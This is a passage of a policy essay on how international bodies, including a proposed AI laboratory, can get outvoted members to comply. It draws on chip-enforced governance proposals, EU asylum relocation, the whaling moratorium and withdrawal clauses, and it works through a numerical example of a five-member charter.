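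Under a rule requiring seven of ten votes, an outvoted member could not keep the old rules for long, because each update would expire after a period such as three months and any chip without a valid one would lock. The member could still leave gradually by making ordinary chips, but this would give the others time to react.

Aarne and Petrie expect each major state to demand enough votes to block an update by itself, which in this example means four votes. The other states could combine against a state that lacked a blocking share. They might pass rules that slowed a type of chip or model used mainly in that state, or threaten to pass such rules to make a leading AI developer share its technology. No known mechanism could guarantee that future rules would be neutral. States might accept the risk if they were unsure who would be outvoted. Maggi and Morelli's majority rule depends on the same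 uncertainty.

Aarne and Petrie therefore concentrate on a simpler system in which every major state or bloc must approve changes. A single objector could again block decisions, which is more dangerous here because if one state refused to sign any update, every chip could lock when the current rules expired. They suggest letting a smaller number of members extend the existing rules, and possibly giving chips a basic set of permitted uses that no vote could remove.

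Aarne and Petrie also model whether two rival blocs would keep such an agreement. Suppose winning an AI race is worth 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power, losing is worth nothing, and the side that defects first has a 75 per cent chance of winning. Defection then has an expected value of 1.125, against 1 for cooperation. A catastrophe risk of about 11 per cent would cancel that advantage. Aarne and Petrie put the necessary risk at about 10 per cent, provided both sides believe in it.

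They think an agreement that only verifies compliance would probably be more stable than one enforced by the chips themselves. If verification reveals cheating, the other side can drop its own restrictions immediately. But if one side secretly learns to bypass the rules on its chips, its rival's chips remain restricted, and the cheater may build a larger lead. A drafter could start with chips that report their activity and reserve automatic enforcement for narrow rules that every major state accepts.

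### Relocating asylum seekers in the EU

The EU has courts, a budget and benefits that few members would give up, so outvoted members there should be unusually likely to comply. In September 2015 its governments voted to move 120,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece to other member states over two years. The Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia voted against and Finland abstained, according to the Council of the EU. AGI's *EU greenlights divisive plan to relocate 120, 000 refugees* (2015) reported that Poland voted in favour, but Poland later refused to take part.

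Slovakia and Hungary asked the Court of Justice of the EU to annul the decision. ECRE, a European alliance of refugee organisations, reported that the court dismissed both challenges in full on 6 September 2017. The scheme had 20 days left, and member states had relocated only 27,695 people. Slovakia had taken 16, according to DW's *The EU migrant relocation and resettlement scheme*.

The European Commission's factsheet *Relocation* (2017) compares what countries had done by November with what they had legally agreed to do under the 2015 decision and a smaller scheme adopted days earlier:

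| Country | Vote on the 2015 decision | Legal commitment | People taken in | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Abstained | 2,078 | 1,980 | 95% |
| Germany | For | 27,536 | 9,169 | 33% |
| France | For | 19,714 | 4,699 | 24% |
| Austria | For | 1,953 | 15 | 0.8% |
| Czech Republic | Against | 2,691 | 12 | 0.4% |
| Hungary | Against | 1,294 | 0 | 0% |

A country's vote only partly predicted whether it complied. Finland did not support the decision but almost met its commitment. Austria supported it but took 15 people, though the EU had temporarily suspended part of Austria's obligation.

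Open refusal also explains only part of the shortfall. Across both schemes, countries relocated 34,705 of the 98,256 people they had legally agreed to take. The European Court of Auditors mainly blamed the early difficulty Italy and Greece had in identifying and registering eligible people. Even if the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia had met their commitments in full, countries would have relocated fewer than half the people they had agreed to take.

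For those four governments, the burden of obeying was mostly political. The Commission's original plan would have moved 54,000 asylum seekers out of Hungary, far more than Hungary later had to take in. Hungary turned the offer down because it rejected compulsory relocation itself, although a drafter who counted only people or money would have expected it to accept.

Members that refused to comply faced almost no penalty while the scheme lasted. The Commission sued Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic in 2017 and won on 2 April 2020, according to Agence Europe's *Budapest, Warsaw and Prague could not evade their obligations*. The scheme had ended by then. The Commission had asked the court only to declare a breach, and Courthouse News reported that further consequences were unclear. The EU can punish defiance more severely. In 2024 the court fined Hungary €200 million, plus €1 million a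 day, for ignoring a different asylum ruling, and the Commission began deducting the money from Hungary's EU funds. But penalties imposed years after the deadline do little to make members comply with a decision that lasts two years.

The EU's 2024 migration pact instead requires each country to contribute a share but lets it choose between taking people in, paying €20,000 per person and providing help such as staff or equipment. Dawn's *EU talks on relocation of asylum seekers hit roadblock* reported in October 2025 that Poland, Austria, Belgium and Sweden would accept no relocated asylum seekers. Belgium and Sweden then together pledged about €25 million, while Poland and Austria obtained full deductions from their shares because of the migration they had already faced.

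The Council of the EU's *Implementing Decision on the establishment of the Annual Solidarity Pool for 2026* (2025) set the first annual pool at 21,000 relocations or €420 million. Hungary and Slovakia voted against and pledged nothing, although Hungary could have met its share with about €7 million. Spain abstained and complained, in a statement the Council published, that "real solidarity" came to 962 relocations and €74.66 million. At €20,000 per relocation, the two together are worth about €94 million, or 22 per cent of the target.

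Spain's count seems to leave out Germany and France, which together pledged almost 8,000 places. Countries could meet such pledges by taking responsibility for asylum seekers who had already moved there from Italy, Greece, Spain or Cyprus, so whether the first pool failed depends partly on whether those people count.

On 3 December 2026 ministers agreed on a pool of 30,000 relocations or €600 million for 2027. The Brussels Times' *EU to finalise migration solidarity pool as six nations seek exemptions* reports that five countries have full exemptions and Bulgaria will take ten people. Formal adoption should follow later in the month. Mediafax's *România, printre țările care pot primi sprijin european pentru migrație* reports that this time Hungary pledged help worth €9.9 million and Slovakia €5.9 million, mainly staff, equipment and technical support. If their shares are the same as in 2026,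 both have pledged almost exactly what they owe.

Two governments that would not relocate people under a court ruling have offered to contribute in another form. They have not yet delivered this help, and one year's pledges are weak evidence. Letting members choose how to contribute works when other members can take over the burden. The laboratory could accept money from an outvoted member instead of staff, but not instead of access to a model.

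### The whaling moratorium

In July 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to reduce commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. The vote narrowly exceeded the three-quarters majority that the whaling convention requires. The convention lets any member exempt itself by objecting within 90 days, and Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union did so.

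Japan gave up its objection because it faced a penalty from outside the Commission. Under an American law, any country that undermined whale conservation could lose at least half of its fishing rights in American waters. The fish Japan caught there were worth much more to it than whales. Japan agreed to end commercial whaling by 1988, and in return the United States did not impose the penalty.

Meanwhile, American boats were taking over those fishing grounds, and by 1988 Japan had no fishing rights there left to lose. It had stopped commercial whaling but continued to catch whales under an exception for scientific research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled by 12 votes to 4 that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify for the exception. Japan ended that programme and started a new one the following year.

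In September 2018 Japan proposed that the International Whaling Commission allow some commercial whaling again, and lost by 41 votes to 27. It gave notice that December, left on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day. After the vote, Japan had little prospect of getting the decision it wanted by staying, so it had less to lose by leaving than before.

The moratorium still led most whaling countries to stop. Even Japan confined its hunting to its own waters when it left the International Whaling Commission, ending an Antarctic programme that had killed 333 whales a year. Norway kept its objection to the moratorium, so it could resume commercial whaling in 1993 without leaving. Iceland left in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation that exempted it from the moratorium.

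A country that depends on imported chips may accept tests it opposes if other countries threaten to withhold chips. That threat will weaken as the country builds its own factories, so an AI body that relies on foreign pressure needs to make membership more valuable before then.

### Notice periods and the debts of a departing member

A withdrawal clause sets the terms for leaving lawfully, including how much notice a member must give. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice and an explanation of the "extraordinary events" behind the withdrawal. UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, requires between one and two years' notice. A longer notice period makes it harder to escape a particular decision. If the laboratory requires a test within six months and members must give a year's notice, the outvoted government cannot lawfully avoid the test by leaving.

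Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, withdrawal normally ends a state's future duties but not those it has already incurred. Founding agreements should still list the debts that survive, because pensions, leases and multi-year projects may fall due after a member has left. Britain left the EU in January 2020 but will keep making payments to it for decades, because they include pensions.

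The American departures of 2026 show that a clause can do little to keep a powerful member that has decided to leave. On 7 January President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, including 31 UN bodies. For the UN bodies, the order defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding as far as the law allows. The United States left the World Health Organization (WHO) on 22 January and the Paris climate agreement on 27 January, each after a year's notice. It is due to leave UNESCO on 31 December.

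The WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause. When the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on one year's notice if it met its financial obligations for the current year. When it left, it owed about $260 million, and American officials denied that it had to pay before leaving. The WHO had already cut its planned 2026–27 budget by about a fifth, and its members had agreed to raise their compulsory contributions by 20 per cent.

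Most of these departures did not follow a lost vote. The administration valued membership less than its predecessors had, so even a body that never outvotes anyone may lose its largest contributor. The laboratory could hold a deposit of one year's contribution from each member and keep it if the member left with unpaid debts. It is easier to collect a deposit from governments that are eager to join than a debt from governments that are leaving.

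The founding agreement should also limit how a member can use its notice of withdrawal. A departing member should have no vote on decisions that take effect after it leaves. A member might also give notice only to frighten the others, then cancel it. The EU's court ruled in 2018 that Britain could cancel its notice without the other members' consent. If the laboratory followed that rule, a government could threaten to leave after every lost vote at almost no risk. Requiring the other members' approval to cancel a notice after the first three months would make the threat riskier.

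### Whether a right to leave empties majority rule

Supporters of a right to leave can argue that it answers much of the objection to consent given in advance. A government that joined in 2027 may not have foreseen a decision taken in 2032, but if it could have left and chose to stay, it has accepted the arrangement again. The right also restrains the majority, which must avoid decisions that would make a member better off leaving. Governments that would never sign a permanent commitment may agree to majority voting if they can leave.

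The opposing argument is that if members can end a duty by leaving, it binds them only when complying is easy. Members with the best alternatives can threaten to leave most convincingly, so the majority will be more lenient with them than with others. An AI body would face this problem with the countries that host most frontier developers. The shipping vote suggested that the same problem arises with other powerful states.

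Forbidding withdrawal would not stop an outvoted member from leaving. The UN Charter has no withdrawal clause, but Indonesia stopped taking part in 1965 and returned the following year. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with immediate effect, despite the treaty's three-month notice period, and other states still disagree about whether it left lawfully. When a member leaves without an agreed procedure, the others lose the notice, the payments and possibly the inspections that an orderly exit would have given them.

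The case for a right to leave is strongest for shared costs and ordinary standards. The remaining members can reduce the budget or keep the standard among themselves, and a majority that drives members away has probably asked too much. The case against it is much stronger when the body exists to control a danger inside the departing member's territory. If a government leaves rather than have a model tested, the model is no safer for the others.

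The agreement's rules on testing and the security of model weights should still bind a departing member for models already in training, as in the contract suggested for AI companies. This gives the other members some protection for the life of those models. For later models, they would have to rely on market access, chip supplies or direct negotiation, as they would if that government had never joined.

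## A worked example: one charter and three contested votes

Before anyone signs a founding agreement, its drafter can test it by inventing a few contested votes and working out who would obey. This example does so for a body of five governments, A to E. All the figures are invented, including what each government gains from membership. The charter has six articles:

> 1. A, B, C, D and E pay 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8 per cent of the budget. Each member has one budget vote for each percentage point it pays.
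> 2. The Council adopts the annual budget if it receives at least 67 of the 100 budget votes.
> 3. The Council adopts a standard if at least four of the five members vote for it, with one vote each.
> 4. Any member may request a test of a frontier model in another member's territory. The test goes ahead unless at least four members vote to stop it, with one vote each.
> 5. These decisions bind every member, including those that voted against them.
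> 6. A member that refuses to follow a decision loses its membership. It also owes $300 million if it refused a standard, or $150 million if it refused a test.

Every government here has a δ of 0.8, so the compliance condition becomes c ≤ p + 4v, meaning that the cost of obeying must not exceed the penalty plus the value of four years of membership. The yearly value of membership, v, is $100 million for A, $20 million for C and $10 million for D. Each vote starts from the charter as signed, with a budget of $400 million.

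### Vote 1: a larger budget

A, B and E vote to raise the budget to $500 million. They have 40 + 25 + 8 = 73 votes, six more than they need. C and D vote against.

C's bill rises from $60 million to $75 million, so c is $15 million. Article 6 sets no fine for unpaid contributions, so p is zero:

> 15 ≤ 0 + 4 × 20 = 80

If the extra $15 million is a single payment, C pays it with $65 million to spare. But higher budgets tend to last. If C expects to pay the extra amount every year, the total in today's terms is $15 million ÷ (1 − 0.8) = $75 million. C still pays, but with only $5 million to spare.

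D has a stronger reason to object, because it owes an extra $12 million a year for a membership worth $10 million a year. If the increase is permanent, D would do best to give notice and leave. A fine for late payment would not stop D from leaving, because it could pay what it owed until its notice ran out.

The drafter should therefore limit the increase. If the Council could raise the budget by no more than 20 per cent a year, D would owe an extra $9.6 million and membership would still be worth slightly more than it cost. D might then try to stay without paying, since paying would cost it $48 million over time and expulsion only $40 million. A fine of at least $8 million would remove that incentive. A second increase of the same size would still cause D to leave, so the charter also needs a ceiling on the total.

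A and B cannot pass this budget without E, so E could demand a favour in return for its support. Lowering the threshold to 65 would prevent that, but A and B could then decide how much everyone pays.

### Vote 2: a standard that costs one member $900 million

B, C, D and E vote for a standard on guarding model weights. Four of the five members agree, so it passes. A's developers would have to postpone several releases while they rebuilt their security, at a cost of $900 million:

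> 900 > 300 + 4 × 100 = 700

A refuses. The $700 million may even be too high, because it assumes that the others would expel A. Maggi and Morelli suggest expulsion as a more credible punishment than ending all cooperation, since the remaining members may lose little by expelling someone. Here they would lose a lot, because keeping a $400 million budget without A would require C to pay $100 million a year instead of $60 million, and the extra $40 million is twice what membership is worth to C. If A saw only an even chance of expulsion, the right side would fall to $500 million.

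A weighted vote would have failed, because the four supporters have 60 votes and need 67. Intelsat, the satellite organisation, allowed its governors to override such a block. Under Article IX of its later agreement, reproduced in JAXA's *Board of Governors*, a substantive decision needed the support of either four governors with two thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, however many votes they held. On a board of 20, 17 governors could therefore overrule a member with 40 per cent of the votes. The risk of such a rule, as Vote 2 shows, is that members can outvote their largest payer but may not be able to make it comply.

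The drafter could try three repairs. One is to phase the standard in. Postponing all of it would only postpone A's refusal. It works better to apply the standard to a quarter of A's models each year:

> 225 + 180 + 144 + 115 = $664 million

A complies, and keeps complying because the remaining bill shrinks every year. Three yearly steps of $300 million would not be enough, since together they are worth only $732 million.

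Another fix is to pay A $200 million in compensation, which lowers its cost to exactly $700 million. A then complies, but with no margin. If the money arrived a year after A had done the work, A would value it at only $160 million and would refuse. A deposit from the supporters therefore helps only if the body releases it as soon as inspectors confirm the work.

Each supporter must also be willing to pay, which in Maggi and Morelli's model means that its payment can't exceed the value of the future cooperation it would lose by withholding it. If the four divided the $200 million in proportion to their budget shares, C would owe $50 million, well below its $80 million limit, and D would owe $40 million, exactly its limit. Raising the total to $250 million to give A some margin would push D over its limit, so B would have to pay more.

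In Maggi and Morelli's model, a supporter that votes no in the hope of compensation gains only if the proposal passes without its vote. Here the standard would fail without that vote, because it has exactly the four votes it needs. If three votes were enough, one of the four supporters could pretend to object.

The last repair is to let A block standards by requiring 67 weighted votes as well as four members. A would then have no standard to refuse, because the standard would not pass. But the body would also lose every standard that A would vote against but still obey, including any that would cost A up to $700 million. Maggi and Morelli found that, among members with identical prospects, rules that treat everyone equally are easier to enforce than rules that favour one member, because favouring one leaves another with less to lose. A is far from identical to the others, but a block would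 still make membership less valuable to them.

| Repair | Cost to A in today's terms | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Postpone everything for two years | $576 million now, $900 million when due | A accepts, then refuses |
| Phase in over four years | $664 million | A complies |
| Pay $200 million on completion | $700 million | A just complies |
| Pay $200 million a year later | $740 million | A refuses |
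| Give A a block | None | There is no standard |

Compensation is the best choice for this standard because a phase-in would leave some of A's models poorly guarded for three years. A phase-in would be cheaper for a standard that does some good even when developers follow only part of it, such as a duty to report incidents.

### Vote 3: a test of D's model

A requests a test of a frontier model made in D's territory. D and E vote to stop it. Article 4 requires four votes to do that, so the test goes ahead. Giving the testers access would cost D $60 million:

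> 60 ≤ 150 + 4 × 10 = 190

D admits the testers. But suppose the charter instead required four votes to start a test. The three votes from A, B and C would no longer be enough, so there would be no test and D would not have to decide whether to admit testers, even though all five governments held the same views as before.

The reversed rule's one advantage is that it protects D from a request meant only to delay its model. A drafter can get much of that protection without reversing the default. Under the treaty text published by CTBTO, the organisation preparing for the nuclear test ban, a state that abuses its right to request inspections can lose that right, and its seat on the Executive Council, for a time. The charter should also prevent members from using debate to hold up a test. *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, in the chemical weapons treaty, provides that its Council's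 deliberations "shall not delay the inspection process".

Unlike those two treaties, this charter lets the member under inspection vote. Barring D from voting would be fairer, but the drafter would then have to reconsider the four-vote threshold. Under Article 4, all four remaining members would have to agree to stop a test. Under the reversed rule, all four would have to agree to start one, so E could block it alone. Barring A too, as the requesting member, would leave only three voters, making four votes impossible, as in the laboratory case.

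D's compliance depends on the $150 million fine, which an expelled member might never pay. Without the fine, complying would cost D $60 million and refusing would cost it $40 million, so D would refuse. If each member had deposited one year's contribution on joining, the body would already hold $48 million of D's money. Forfeiting that deposit would raise D's cost of refusing to $88 million, enough to make it comply.

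The drafter could also lower D's cost. The *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996) lets a country that pays for certain monitoring facilities deduct the expense from its contributions over several years, up to half of each year's bill. If the charter applied this to tests, D could deduct $24 million in each of the next two years and $12 million in the third. Those deductions are worth about $41 million today, so D's cost would fall to about $19 million. D would then comply even without a fine, but the other members would have to make up the $60 million.

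None of this would be enough to keep D in if it expected such a test every year, because it would be paying $60 million a year for a membership worth $10 million. The charter should therefore limit how often members can request tests of the same developer. The test ban treaty has a milder limit, under which no country has to accept two inspections at once.

### Which invented numbers matter most

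A useful check is to change one number at a time and see which reverses the result with the smallest percentage change. In the table, the budget increase is permanent and the test happens once.

| Result | Cost of obeying against cost of refusing | Most sensitive number | Where the result changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| C pays | $75 million against $80 million | v, $20 million | Below $18.75 million |
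| A refuses | $900 million against $700 million | δ, 0.8 | At about 0.86 |
| D admits the testers | $60 million against $190 million | p, $150 million | Below $20 million |

C's decision is the least certain of the three. A fall of about 6 per cent in either v or δ would reverse it. If the increase lasted only one year, v could fall to $3.75 million before C refused.

A small increase in A's patience does as much to secure its compliance as a large increase in the penalty. With δ at 0.8, the fine would have to rise from $300 million to $500 million before A complied. But δ is the hardest of these numbers to observe, and a change of government can alter it. δ may also affect the choice of voting rule. In a similar model of repeated decisions, *Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations* (2020) found that the best self-enforcing arrangement amounts to a set of voting weights, and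 examined how that arrangement depends on δ.

D would comply even if it placed no value on membership, as long as it expected to pay the fine. If it expected to be expelled for refusing, about a 13 per cent chance of also paying the fine would be enough. The result of the vote depends on whether the charter requires four votes to stop a test or four to start one.

### A checklist for reading a real charter

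1. **Does the legal text match the summary?** In Forethought's design for an international AGI project, the rule that two thirds of the founders must agree to major decisions appears in the summary but not in the draft treaty text. Without that rule, and if non-voting equity does not count, the United States could take those decisions alone until countries outside the founding group held more than 11 per cent of the equity.
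2. **Who decides which voting rule applies?** At Intelsat, the chairman decided whether a question was procedural or substantive. Two thirds of the governors present and voting could overrule him, with one vote each, so a large investor had no extra say.
3. **Which is the smallest group that can pass each kind of decision, and which is the smallest that can block it?** Absences count too. Intelsat's board could meet with all but three governors present, regardless of their votes, so its largest investor could not prevent a meeting by staying away.
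4. **What happens if there is no majority?** The answer may be that a test goes ahead, that the old budget continues or that nothing happens.
5. **Can a member vote on its own case?** If not, enough voters must remain to reach the required number.
6. **What would a decision cost the member most likely to lose, and how often would it pay?** A yearly cost that exceeds the yearly value of membership gives that member a reason to leave.
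7. **Does the penalty need another vote?** Under the test ban treaty, the conference of members may suspend a state's rights if it fails to correct a problem in time, but has to decide to do so. Forethought's draft treats enforcement as a major decision, so the United States could block enforcement against itself.
8. **Will the numbers still mean the same in a few years?** Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years, a fixed limit would allow models that once needed 81 times as much computation.
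9. **Do the members really vote?** OPCW's *Executive Council* describes a formal two-thirds rule for matters of substance at the chemical weapons organisation, but notes that in practice consensus has generally guided the Council. A reader should look for a decision that the body adopted over a member's objection, and find out whether that member complied.
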